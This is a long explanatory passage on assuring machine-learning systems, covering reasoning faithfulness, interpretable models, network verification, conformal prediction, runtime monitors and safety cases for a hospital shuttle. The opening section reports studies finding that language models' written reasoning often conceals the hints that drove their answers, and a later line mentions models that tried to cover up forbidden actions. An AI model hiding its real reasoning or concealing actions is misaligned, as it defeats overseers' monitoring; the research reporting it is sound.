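Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a few driving models do the same before they steer. This written explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. A sensible explanation can be unfaithful, just as people sometimes give a respectable reason for a choice they made from habit.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues pushed language models towards wrong answers, for example by showing them sample questions whose right answer was always option A. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern and often gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested newer models by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases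 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

Circuit tracing has revealed a case in which a model's explanation of its answer did not match how it computed that answer. When a Claude model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. It had presumably learned to add from one set of examples and to explain addition from another.

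More capable models may reveal less of their reasoning in writing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An assessor who relied on one version's written reasoning would therefore have to check again that the next version's is faithful.

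There is less evidence on driving models. In 2018 Jinkyu Kim and colleagues trained a network to describe a car's actions in words. They distinguished explanations tied to the parts of the image that the controller used from rationalisations, which merely fit the action. Nvidia reported in 2025 that further training made the actions of its Alpamayo-R1 driving model 37% more consistent with its written reasoning. But reasoning can be consistent with an action without having caused it. Suppose a car brakes because the vehicle in front has braked, but its written reasoning gives a red light as the cause. If the light is red, the reasoning and the action are consistent, but the car may still run a red light when there is no vehicle in front.

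An assessor can test in simulation whether a model's stated reason for an action is the real one by changing the stated cause. Suppose the hospital shuttle stops in 200 simulated scenes that contain no other good reason to stop, such as a pedestrian on the crossing, and writes each time that it is stopping for a red light. The assessor turns every light green and changes nothing else. If the shuttle still stops in 60 of the scenes, the red light wasn't necessary for those stops. The assessor can also edit the shuttle's explanation, replacing "red light" with "green light" before the model chooses its path. If the path stays the same in every scene, the explanation probably has little influence on the driving.

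### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should build models that are interpretable by design instead of explaining black-box models. An interpretable model is restricted to a form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules, so the calculation itself is the explanation.

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the original black-box model could replace it. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are. An explanation may also match the model's outputs while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal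 history, which are correlated with race in the data. An explanation that mentioned race could then predict the scores well without describing how COMPAS calculates them.

Complicated models also invite mistakes in use. If clerks enter 130 factors for COMPAS and get each one wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. Rudin compares COMPAS with a model of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

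- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- someone with more than three earlier offences.

Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of correct and false predictions were similar to those of COMPAS.

A computer found these rules by searching for the list that minimised

error rate + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the search adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but the software solved this case in under a minute.

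Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Larger gains came from reading the models to find errors in the data and then correcting them.

The main reply is that a system should be judged by how well it performs in tests, whether or not anyone understands it. In 2020 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton asked people to imagine choosing between a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate and a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate, and asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long relied on treatments such as aspirin and lithium, which they adopted on evidence of their effects before anyone knew how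 the drugs worked.

This argument is convincing if the 90% comes from a trial on patients like the ones the surgeon will treat. An assessor often has only a figure from elsewhere, such as the developer's results for the original Epic sepsis model, which the Michigan hospital couldn't reproduce. Knowing which features a model uses then helps the assessor decide what to test, but it can't replace testing. For example, a reader of the three rules can see that they would need checking in a county where police make arrests differently, but not how much the error rate would change.

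The reply is also strong for systems that work from raw images. A rule such as "predict a pedestrian if pixel 5,012 is darker than pixel 5,340" is short but doesn't help a reader understand the prediction. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but maintains that designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier designed to produce maps of how much each patch of the picture contributes to the output. Randomising the classifier's parameters changed the maps greatly, so they depend on what it learned. But like other saliency maps, they don't show whether a patch containing a cyclist matters because of the cyclist or the cycle lane underneath.

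Many machines can combine the two approaches. In the shuttle, a neural network could detect objects and estimate their distance and speed, and a few written rules could determine when to brake. Engineers could then review the rules like conventional software, but the rules could not respond to a cyclist the network missed.

Rudin proposes two requirements for companies that sell black-box models. The stricter one would forbid such a model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The milder one would make the company report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. This would suit an approval process well because it still allows a better black box and shows the assessor how much more accurate it is. If a hospital alarm with ten visible rules caught 79% of cases and a neural network caught 80% with the same number of false alarms, the hospital could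 decide whether catching one more case in a hundred justified using a model whose workings its doctors couldn't inspect.

### Using explanations in an approval

Explanations are most useful for finding shortcuts, because a single confirmed case is enough to act on. Rudin cites the pneumonia study by Zech's team, which noticed that its network was using the word "portable" printed on some X-rays taken with portable machines, which hospitals tend to use for patients too ill to leave their beds. If a saliency map suggests such a shortcut, an assessor can cover the word on a few hundred images and measure how much the predictions change. This test is valid even if the attribution method behind the map is unreliable.

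The National Academies compare explanations to programmers' debugging tools. The explanations they discuss include methods that trace an output to the training examples that most influenced it. If a detector mistakes a trailer for open sky, such a method might trace the error to a batch of wrongly labelled pictures. The committee warns that both kinds of explanation take a lot of labour. Reviewing 300 saliency maps at two minutes each takes ten hours, and the reviewer has to be able to recognise a suspicious one.

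An inquiry after an accident is easier because investigators need to explain only one event. They can replay the recorded scene on a frozen model, removing one object or changing one group of activations at a time to find out which changes prevent the crash. This may show what caused that accident, but they still have to test the repaired model on other scenes. Lindsey describes a growing need for similar investigations into language models that have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

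Clean explanations can't prove that a fault is absent, however many there are, because they cover only a sample of inputs. Suppose a reviewer examines explanations for 300 randomly chosen test images and finds no sign of a shortcut. By the rule of three, the shortcut could be visible in up to 1% of such explanations. If the method reveals the shortcut only half the time that the model uses it, the model could be using it on up to 2% of images. Both limits apply only to images from the same distribution as the test images. If the shortcut depends on a label printed by a type of scanner that the laboratory doesn't own, none of the 300 explanations could reveal it.

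## Proving limited properties and guarding the system while it runs

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, whereas tests and explanations cover only a sample. But engineers can prove only limited properties of a neural network, so they also add safeguards that work while the system runs.

### What a verifier proves

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that the network gives an acceptable output for every input in the set. It finds a proof, finds a counterexample (an input in the set that gives an unacceptable output), or runs out of time.

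Suppose a tiny braking network has two inputs, the closing speed s and the wetness of the road w, both scaled to small numbers. It has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, s − w)

h₂ = max(0, s + w)

The network's braking demand is h₁ + h₂. The engineers require a demand of at least 1.5 whenever s is between 1 and 2 and w is between 0 and 1.

The simplest method, interval bounds, works out the lowest and highest possible value at each step. The first neuron lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2, and the second between 1 + 0 = 1 and 2 + 1 = 3, so their sum lies between 1 and 5. Since 1 is less than 1.5, the method fails to prove the requirement. The requirement is still true, because the demand here always equals 2s and can't fall below 2. The bound is too loose because the method adds the lowest value of h₁, which occurs on the wettest road, to the lowest value of h₂, which occurs on the driest, and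 a road can't be both.

Splitting the range solves the problem. If w is between 0 and 0.5, h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ at least 1. If w is between 0.5 and 1, h₁ is at least 0 and h₂ at least 1.5. The sum is at least 1.5 in both halves, which completes the proof. Modern verifiers calculate tighter bounds than these and split further where necessary, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

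### From a collision-avoidance network to 138 million parameters

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and applied it to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. One property they checked was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

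Each neuron in these networks is either off, with an output of zero, or on, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, a 91-digit number. Reluplex avoided most of them by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. Even so, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of its 186 ACAS Xu problems.

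Verifiers now also attempt much larger networks, but the input sets tend to be much less useful to an assessor:

| Task in the competition | Parameters | Inputs the proof must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | Ranges of distance, direction and speed |
| Predicting the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | For example, up to 16 sensor readings changed by 5–40% |
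| Recognising indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Views from a camera moved by about 0.01 millimetres or turned very slightly |
| Classifying photographs | 138 million | One photograph with changes to between one pixel and all of them |

Time remains a problem for networks far smaller than the largest of these. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of six image classifiers that their developers had trained to make proofs easier. The competition's winning tool had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems and failed to settle 2,994 of them. It left 14% of one classifier's problems unsettled. That classifier labelled 85% of its small test photographs correctly, but the tool could prove for only 60% of the photographs that the label would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. The classifiers trained for changes of up to 8 steps labelled about 57%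 of photographs correctly, with proofs for about 35%.

An assessor also has to trust the verifier, which is a complicated program. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and it includes 100 artificial problems whose answers the organisers know in advance. The tool in second place, Vibecheck, was written with an AI coding assistant in two months. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the chip in a car rounds numbers, so a result very close to the limit may not hold for the network as it runs. An assessor can reduce this risk by requiring a margin, such as a proven braking demand of 1.6 where 1.5 would be enough.

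### The set of images nobody can write down

For ACAS Xu, the statement "another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching" can be written as ranges for the five inputs. Nobody knows how to express a comparable statement for a camera, such as "the image contains a pedestrian", in terms of pixels.

Ranges of pixel values don't solve the problem. An engineer can let every pixel in a photograph of a pedestrian vary by up to 2 steps out of 255, but all the images in that set look almost the same. If the pedestrian moves one pixel to the left, the pixels along the edge of a dark coat against a white wall may change by 150 steps, so the new image falls outside the set. Covering all pedestrians would take an astronomical number of such sets. Someone would also have to decide which images belonged in them, and a program that could do this reliably would already be the pedestrian detector the engineers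 want.

One way around this is to have a second network generate the images. In one of the competition's tasks, the inputs are an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, plus two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. A generator network turns these four numbers into a camera image, and a controller network uses the image to steer. The verifier treats the two networks as one, so it can prove that a property holds for every image the generator would produce for a given range of positions. The proof doesn't cover images the generator can't produce, so if the generator's training images included no wet taxiways, for example, the proof may not cover reflections.

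The National Academies conclude that large perception networks still have to be verified by testing. Proofs are more useful for the smaller components that act on a perception network's output. In the hospital shuttle, engineers could prove that the planner always brakes when the detector reports an obstacle within 18 metres. Zheng and colleagues recommend concentrating formal proofs on components like the planner, where people can state what correct behaviour is. The proof would not cover obstacles that the detector fails to report.

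### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If nobody can prove that a neural network recognises every pedestrian, the system can at least try to flag inputs unlike the network's training data. A novelty detector usually does this by comparing the network's internal representation of a new object with its representations of known ones.

Suppose the shuttle's network represents each object by only two features, width and height. Pedestrians in the training data average 0.5 metres wide, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1.7 metres tall, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The novelty detector flags any object more than three standard deviations from every known class. A rider on a horse, 2.5 metres tall, is more than five standard deviations from the pedestrians, so the detector flags it if it is also more than three from every other class.

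Someone on a mobility scooter outside the hospital might be 0.65 metres wide and 1.4 metres tall. This differs from the average pedestrian by 1.5 standard deviations in width and 2 in height, for a combined distance of √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5, so the detector raises no alarm. The wheels distinguish the scooter from a pedestrian, but the network did not have to learn a feature for wheels in training. The shuttle then predicts that the scooter will move at walking pace. In three seconds, a scooter at 13 km/h covers about 11 metres, compared with about 4 metres for a pedestrian at 5 km/h.

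Lowering the threshold to two standard deviations would catch the scooter but also flag many ordinary pedestrians. New objects are also rare, so most alarms are false, as they were at the general hospital. If one object in a thousand is new, and the detector flags 90% of new objects and 1% of familiar ones, about eleven in twelve alarms are false. An emergency stop after each alarm would make the shuttle unusable. The National Academies suggest less disruptive responses, such as slowing down, approaching until the object is easier to recognise, and leaving plenty of room if it looks able to move.

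Novelty detectors are also awkward to test. Once engineers have collected pictures of a new kind of object, they usually want to train on them, and then the object is no longer new. They can leave a few kinds, such as horses and wheelchairs, out of the training data and measure how often the detector flags them. The result predicts performance in deployment only if those kinds are typical of the new objects the shuttle will meet, which nobody can check beforehand.

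### A margin around each prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin around each prediction, and these margins are guaranteed to contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases. Using it doesn't require describing the inputs or understanding the model.

Suppose the shuttle's model predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Engineers collect 999 calibration cases that the model didn't train on and measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions in each. They sort these errors from smallest to largest. For n cases and an error target δ, the threshold is the error in position

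k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

With 999 cases and a target of 1%, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. If the 990th smallest error is 1.4 metres, the shuttle stays at least 1.4 metres from each predicted position.

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that the 1,000 cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case's error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest, and so inside the circle. This holds however bad the model is, but a worse model has larger errors and therefore a larger circle. A 1% target requires at least 99 calibration cases, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

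The 1% is an average over both the calibration sets the engineers might have collected and the situations the model faces. For one particular set of 999 examples, the true error rate usually lies between about 0.5% and 1.7%. If 10% of cases occur at night, the model could miss 0.5% of the time by day and 5.5% at night and still meet the target.

The guarantee also applies to only one prediction at a time. At ten predictions a second, a ten-minute trip involves 6,000 predictions, and a 1% error rate allows 60 misses. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each recorded journey a single score, its largest error after adjusting for how far ahead each prediction looks. The guarantee then covers the whole journey, but the margins have to be wider.

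Guaranteeing accuracy separately for each group takes more data. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much more for systems that answer only when they are confident enough and otherwise pass the case to a person. If 95% of a system's answers are correct, it needs 179 answered calibration cases to have an 80% chance of showing that at least 90% are. To show this for 50 groups at once, it needs 450 cases in each group. If only 91% of its answers are correct, it needs 13,407 in each. A hospital could therefore have a system that is good enough for every group of patients but be unable to certify it for the smaller ones.

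### Certificates that go out of date

Exchangeability fails whenever data from the field differ from the calibration data. Priye and colleagues measured the effect on a classifier that identifies what people are asking a virtual assistant to do. The target was 90% correct answers.

They first raised the share of requests the assistant has no function for to 30%, which is a form of label shift. With its old thresholds, the system's precision fell to 0.753, so about one answer in four was wrong. Weighting the calibration cases by the true new proportions restored precision to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the researchers had to estimate the proportions, the system answered 68.7% of requests with a precision of 0.867, below the target.

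They then changed the correct answers but not the requests, a form of concept shift that weighting can't correct. When the change affected 5% of confident correct answers, recalibrating on freshly labelled cases brought precision back to 0.913, and the system answered about half the requests. At 10%, recalibration could certify nothing, so the system would have passed every request to a person. At 2.5%, a monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of runs.

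An assessor who receives such a certificate should therefore ask when and where the developer collected the calibration cases, and what would make it expire.

### Two attempts to restore the guarantee

In February 2026 Rahaman and colleagues proposed a way to keep a vehicle's safety margins valid when the behaviour of surrounding traffic changes. The vehicle measures something observable that indicates the change, such as traffic density. A generative model then produces artificial prediction errors typical of those conditions, and the vehicle calculates its conformal threshold from them. Because the artificial errors won't match the real ones exactly, it adds a correction:

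robust threshold = ordinary threshold + correction for a shift of size r

In the version they tested, r limits how far the shift can move the prediction errors. If the ordinary threshold is 1.4 metres and no error can grow by more than 0.3 metres, a threshold of 1.7 metres is safe.

The guarantee depends on r being large enough, which can't be known without some information about the field. Rahaman and colleagues estimate r from a few cases recorded under the new conditions or, if there are none, from cases recorded under the most similar conditions they have. The guarantee also requires the planner to find a path that avoids all the margins at every step. If the margins of two pedestrians cover the whole road, there may be no such path, and the guarantee no longer applies.

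The test used a simulated two-lane corridor with one vehicle and two moving obstacles. The corrected thresholds met the 90% target in ten shifted environments, five of them new to the generative model. Thresholds from the original data led to frequent collisions when the vehicle couldn't replan along the way, and using artificial errors without the correction also led to some collisions. Each planning step took up to half a second with 500 to 1,000 artificial samples, but the simulation advanced in steps of an eighth of a second, so the method would need to be faster to replan at every step. The method also doesn't cover changes that the vehicle itself causes, such as pedestrians stepping back when it approaches.

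A July 2026 study of power grids, *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026), checked a random sample of current cases instead of modelling the shift. Grid operators need to know whether the loss of any single line would overload another. Fully simulating each loss is accurate but slow, so operators use a quick approximation to decide which simulations they can skip. Manoharan set the limit for skipping from past data, aiming for overloads in at most 15% of the skipped cases. When demand rose, the actual share reached 50% to 86% on two of three test grids.

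Manoharan's remedy chooses some possible line losses at random in each control period, runs the full simulation on them, and uses the results to decide which others to skip. If 15 randomly chosen cases would all be safe to skip, the operator can be 90% confident that at most 15% of such cases would cause an overload, because 0.85¹⁵ is less than 0.1. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 230 safe cases. The guarantee holds however the grid has changed, because the sample comes from its current state. If the approximation becomes less accurate, the method runs more full simulations. It avoided 29% to 75% of full simulations in the main tests, but only 16% after a cost-cutting controller pushed one grid into unfamiliar conditions.

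This guarantee limits the share of skipped cases that would cause an overload, but any individual skipped case could still be dangerous. It also holds only if the full simulation is right, and it covers overheating but not voltage problems. The tests used conventional controllers and haven't yet included a learned one.

The audit works for a grid because a trusted answer is available before the operator acts. A hospital could do something similar by having radiologists read a random sample of each day's X-rays before releasing the model's results. This wouldn't work for the shuttle, because nobody knows where a pedestrian will be in two seconds.

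### A simple controller in reserve

If engineers can't prove that a learned controller is safe, they can add components whose safety they can prove. In the simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, a learned controller normally operates the machine while a runtime monitor checks each action it proposes. The monitor allows the action only if a simple, verified backup controller could still bring the machine to safety afterwards. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The proof covers the monitor and the backup, so it holds whatever the learned controller does.

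The shuttle's backup could be a program that only brakes. At 40 km/h on a wet road, the shuttle needs 12.6 metres to stop. If the monitor checks for obstacles every half second, the shuttle can travel another 5.6 metres before the next check. The backup must therefore take over if an obstacle is within 18.2 metres.

The monitor needs its own way of finding obstacles. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a conventional program that groups points from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Geometry guarantees that it detects any obstacle at distance x whose height y is at least

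y = kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the program. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres. At 18.2 metres, the program is sure to detect anything at least 0.46 metres high. A person lying in the road might be only 0.3 metres high, and detection is guaranteed only within 10 metres. To be sure of stopping in that distance, the shuttle would have to drive at no more than 28 km/h.

A backup that only brakes can make a vehicle too cautious. The detector finds obstacles but doesn't identify which lane they are in, so an earlier version of this design often stopped for objects beside the vehicle's path. The 2026 extension adds two links between the learned system and the safety layer. The safety layer can send an obstacle's location to the learned planner so that it can choose another path, which the monitor checks before allowing it. The safety layer can also use the learned system's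 estimate of the lane boundaries to brake for obstacles in the vehicle's own lane but merely release the accelerator for obstacles in the adjacent lane.

Bansal and colleagues tested the second link in a driving simulator. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the learned system's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's lane, the learned system alone crashed in all ten runs, while both versions of the safety layer stopped the vehicle in time. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the earlier version completed the route in one of ten runs and the extended version in seven. In a separate simulation of the first link, the vehicle found a way past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. The tests used clear weather, daylight and no other traffic, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often it would help on a real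 road.

### When the backup fails too

The design protects against a fault in the learned system only if the same fault doesn't affect the safety layer. Suppose both use a program that removes raindrops from the lidar data, and it also removes the points from a child's legs. The learned detector and the safety layer's detector then both miss the child, and the backup never takes over.

Bansal and colleagues describe this with f₁, the probability that a missed obstacle leads to a dangerous action, and f₃, the probability that the shared fault reaches the safety layer. When the shared program and the learned detector have both failed, the probability of danger is f₁ × f₃. If f₁ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, this is 0.45, but it would be zero if the safety layer didn't use the shared program. The researchers therefore forbid the safety layer from using any learned output that the learned obstacle detector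 depends on.

They let it use the lane estimate because lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's outputs. Both can still fail at once, for example in fog, and the extension then protects less than the earlier version. Suppose a lane error leads to danger 20% of the time, an unguarded obstacle error does so 90% of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. If both detectors fail, the probability of danger is 92% with no safety layer, 20% with the earlier version and 56% with the extension. Bansal and colleagues consider this case outside the guarantee of either version, since a car that can't find its lane is already in danger. That accurately describes what they proved, but an assessor still has to ask how often the two detectors fail together. In their test, a single network produced both estimates.

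Separate software doesn't help if a shared sensor fails. The learned system and the safety layer in the test both used lidar data, and the proof assumes that every sensor works. Mud on the scanner could leave both without usable data. Using radar for the safety layer would make this less likely, although what the radar can detect would need its own analysis.

The proof also assumes that a safe action always exists. Braking is safe for the shuttle only while the obstacle stays still or moves away. The shuttle needs about 2.8 seconds to stop, including the half-second delay. A car coming towards it in the shuttle's lane at 50 km/h covers 38 metres in that time and may then hit the stationary shuttle. Bansal and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to obstacles that are not approaching.

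Stopping is sometimes dangerous. If the shuttle's route included a level crossing, a backup that only brakes could leave it on the tracks. The monitor would have to keep the shuttle off the crossing until there was room to stop on the far side, so someone would have to identify the hazard in advance and write the rule. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its backup has to be able to fly and land, and a controller that can do that is much harder to verify than one that only brakes.

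## Making the safety case and deciding on approval

An authority has to reach a single decision about a learned system from separate pieces of evidence, such as a test score, a comparison between a simulator and a track, and a proof about a backup controller. The usual tool for this is a safety case, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is a trustworthy fact such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

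People often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the safety claim. Suppose a detector found all 3,000 pedestrians in last year's recordings. That result supports a claim about next year only if next year's pedestrians will be similar, and someone has to write that assumption down before an assessor can question it.

### A safety case for the hospital shuttle

The hospital shuttle has a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images and a separate lidar program that brakes for any solid object in its path. Suppose the operator lowers the shuttle's top speed from 40 to 25 km/h. On a wet road, it then needs 4.9 metres to stop and can travel another 3.5 metres between the lidar program's checks, which happen every half second, so the program has to detect obstacles 8.4 metres away. With the scanner described earlier, the program is sure to detect anything at least 27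 centimetres high at that distance, including a person lying in the road.

The shuttle has to brake for a pedestrian about 5,000 times a year, and the operator will accept one failure in 100 years. The main claim is therefore that the shuttle fails to brake in time in at most 2 of every million such encounters within its operational design domain (ODD). Four subclaims support this claim.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
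|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle runs only within its ODD | Trials of the roadside visibility sensor and the road thermometer | Conditions at the sensors match the rest of the route | A fog bank or icy patch elsewhere |
| The network misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 | 3,000 independent encounters on the route without a miss | The model is frozen, and future pedestrians resemble the recorded ones | Only 60 of the 3,000 pedestrians used wheelchairs |
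| If the network misses someone, the lidar program fails at most 1 time in 1,000 | A geometric proof, and 3,000 simulated runs without a failure while the network was off | The simulator is accurate, the scanner is clean and the person isn't approaching | Mud on the scanner, or worn brakes |
| The network and the lidar program rarely fail for the same reason | A review of their sensors, software and power supplies | The reviewers found every connection | Spray that affects both cameras and lidar |

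If the subclaims hold, the failure rate is at most 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 per million encounters, which is half the limit. Each of the two test results gives 95% confidence, so the confidence that both 1/1,000 bounds hold is at least 90%.

This result depends heavily on the last subclaim. Suppose 1% of the network's misses happen in heavy spray that also blinds the lidar. The failure rate is then 0.001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 11 per million, more than five times the limit. The 3,000 simulated runs wouldn't reveal this, because they sampled ordinary conditions instead of the conditions in which the network fails. To stay within the limit, no more than about one miss in 1,000 can have a cause that also disables the lidar. Demonstrating that directly would require about 3,000 real misses, which would take 600 years to collect on this route. The engineers have to base their argument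 on the design instead, for example by adding radar or taking the shuttle out of service in heavy spray.

The evidence is also weaker for some pedestrians than for others. A network that missed none of 60 recorded wheelchair users could still be missing 5% of wheelchair users overall. The case therefore supports a limit of only 50 failures per million for wheelchair users. Reducing that to 2 per million would take about 1,500 recorded encounters with no misses, which the operator could stage on a closed part of the route. An assessor could refuse approval until the operator has those recordings, or approve the shuttle with an attendant on board.

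### Two methods for building the case

Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. In its six stages, engineers describe the learned component's role in the vehicle, write its safety requirements, justify the data, justify the training, verify the model, and check that the component still works once installed. For each stage, AMLAS provides a partly written safety argument that the engineers complete with their own evidence.

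Suppose the shuttle's network processes ten images a second and can safely miss a pedestrian in four images in a row, but not five. If it missed 10% of images independently, it would miss five in a row only once in 100,000 times. But a person half hidden by a parked bus may be hard to detect in all five. The safety requirement should therefore limit how often the network misses a pedestrian in five images in a row, because a limit on the percentage of images missed could hide this problem.

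In the data stage, engineers have to show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the shuttle, the recordings must come from its own type of camera, include people carrying umbrellas and pushing beds, be labelled correctly, and contain enough examples of each kind of person. As with any test set, the developers must not see the final verification data.

AMLAS structures the safety case but can't supply the engineering knowledge it needs. *Identifying machine learning deviations*, from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, the York programme behind AMLAS, tells engineers to look for ways a learned element could depart from its required behaviour. It notes that this is often harder than for traditional systems, and its entry for practical guidance reads "To be determined". Markus Borg and colleagues published a complete AMLAS safety case for a pedestrian braking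 system in 2022, but they tested the system only in a simulator.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers the whole autonomous product. It lists many topics that a safety case should address, including maintenance, suppliers, misuse and the company's safety culture. The manufacturer can leave out some topics if it justifies the omission, and an independent assessor reviews the safety case. The standard sets no pass mark or minimum mileage.

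The two methods work well together. The shuttle's engineers could use AMLAS for the subclaim about the network and UL 4600 to look for subclaims they had forgotten. For example, the lidar evidence assumes a clean scanner, so the case also needs evidence that someone cleans it and that the shuttle stops if no one does.

### Whether safety cases encourage one-sided argument

In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but in 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the company preparing it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Many of the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

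Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that making a safety case encourages bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She recommended that engineers instead assume the system is unsafe and search for ways it could cause harm.

Defenders reply that a safety case can include that search. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, easier to understand and more closely tied to the people who operate the system. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a version that lists reasons why each claim might be false. A claim gains support only as evidence rules those reasons out. For the shuttle, the list would include the possibility that spray blinds both the cameras and the lidar, which would count against approval until a test or a design change dealt with it.

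The reply is convincing if someone with an incentive to find faults helps write the list, but much weaker if the manufacturer writes it alone and also chooses and pays the assessor. Lee and colleagues propose software to help a government body or accredited third party check whether a case is complete and its evidence genuine. Such a tool could find a missing test report, but it still takes an engineer who knows the vehicle to notice that two sensors fail in the same weather.

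### Why aviation's software standard doesn't fit

Aviation authorities approve conventional airborne software mainly through DO-178C, a standard published in 2011. It sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and fewer for the rest. The objectives concern how people write, review and test the program, and meeting them does not establish a failure rate.

Requirement tracing, one of the standard's main tools, doesn't work for a neural network because no single parameter corresponds to a requirement. Code coverage, another tool, also fails, but less obviously. Suppose a conventional program brakes if an obstacle is near and the shuttle is moving, or if someone presses the emergency button. The three conditions have eight combinations. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and four well-chosen tests are enough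 here. If the tests never run some part of the code, engineers know that a test or requirement is missing or that the code serves no purpose.

A neural network's program consists mostly of loops that multiply numbers, add them and replace negative results with zero. Processing one photograph runs almost every line of code, and a few more photographs will usually switch most neurons both on and off. Each of these on/off decisions depends on only one condition, so the stricter coverage rule adds nothing. A network with random parameters could achieve the same coverage as a trained one, so coverage provides no evidence about what a network has learned.

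Some researchers have proposed measuring the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising this share did not make tests better at finding faults. DO-178C remains useful for the ordinary code around a network, including the code that loads parameters and does the arithmetic.

### The state of aviation's replacement rules

EASA's alternative is called learning assurance. In its guidance, EASA adds requirements for the data and the training process, and calls for verifying the model twice, once after training and again after engineers convert it to run on the aircraft's computer. The second check is needed because the conversion can change the model's outputs, for example by storing each parameter with fewer digits.

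EASA has not yet turned this approach into final rules. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025, with general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

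The first proposal covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, so it excludes aircraft that fly without human supervision. In June 2026 EASA extended its separate concept paper to reinforcement learning and to what it calls advanced automation, including operations where the user may not be present. A concept paper shows applicants what the agency is considering, but it can't replace an adopted rule.

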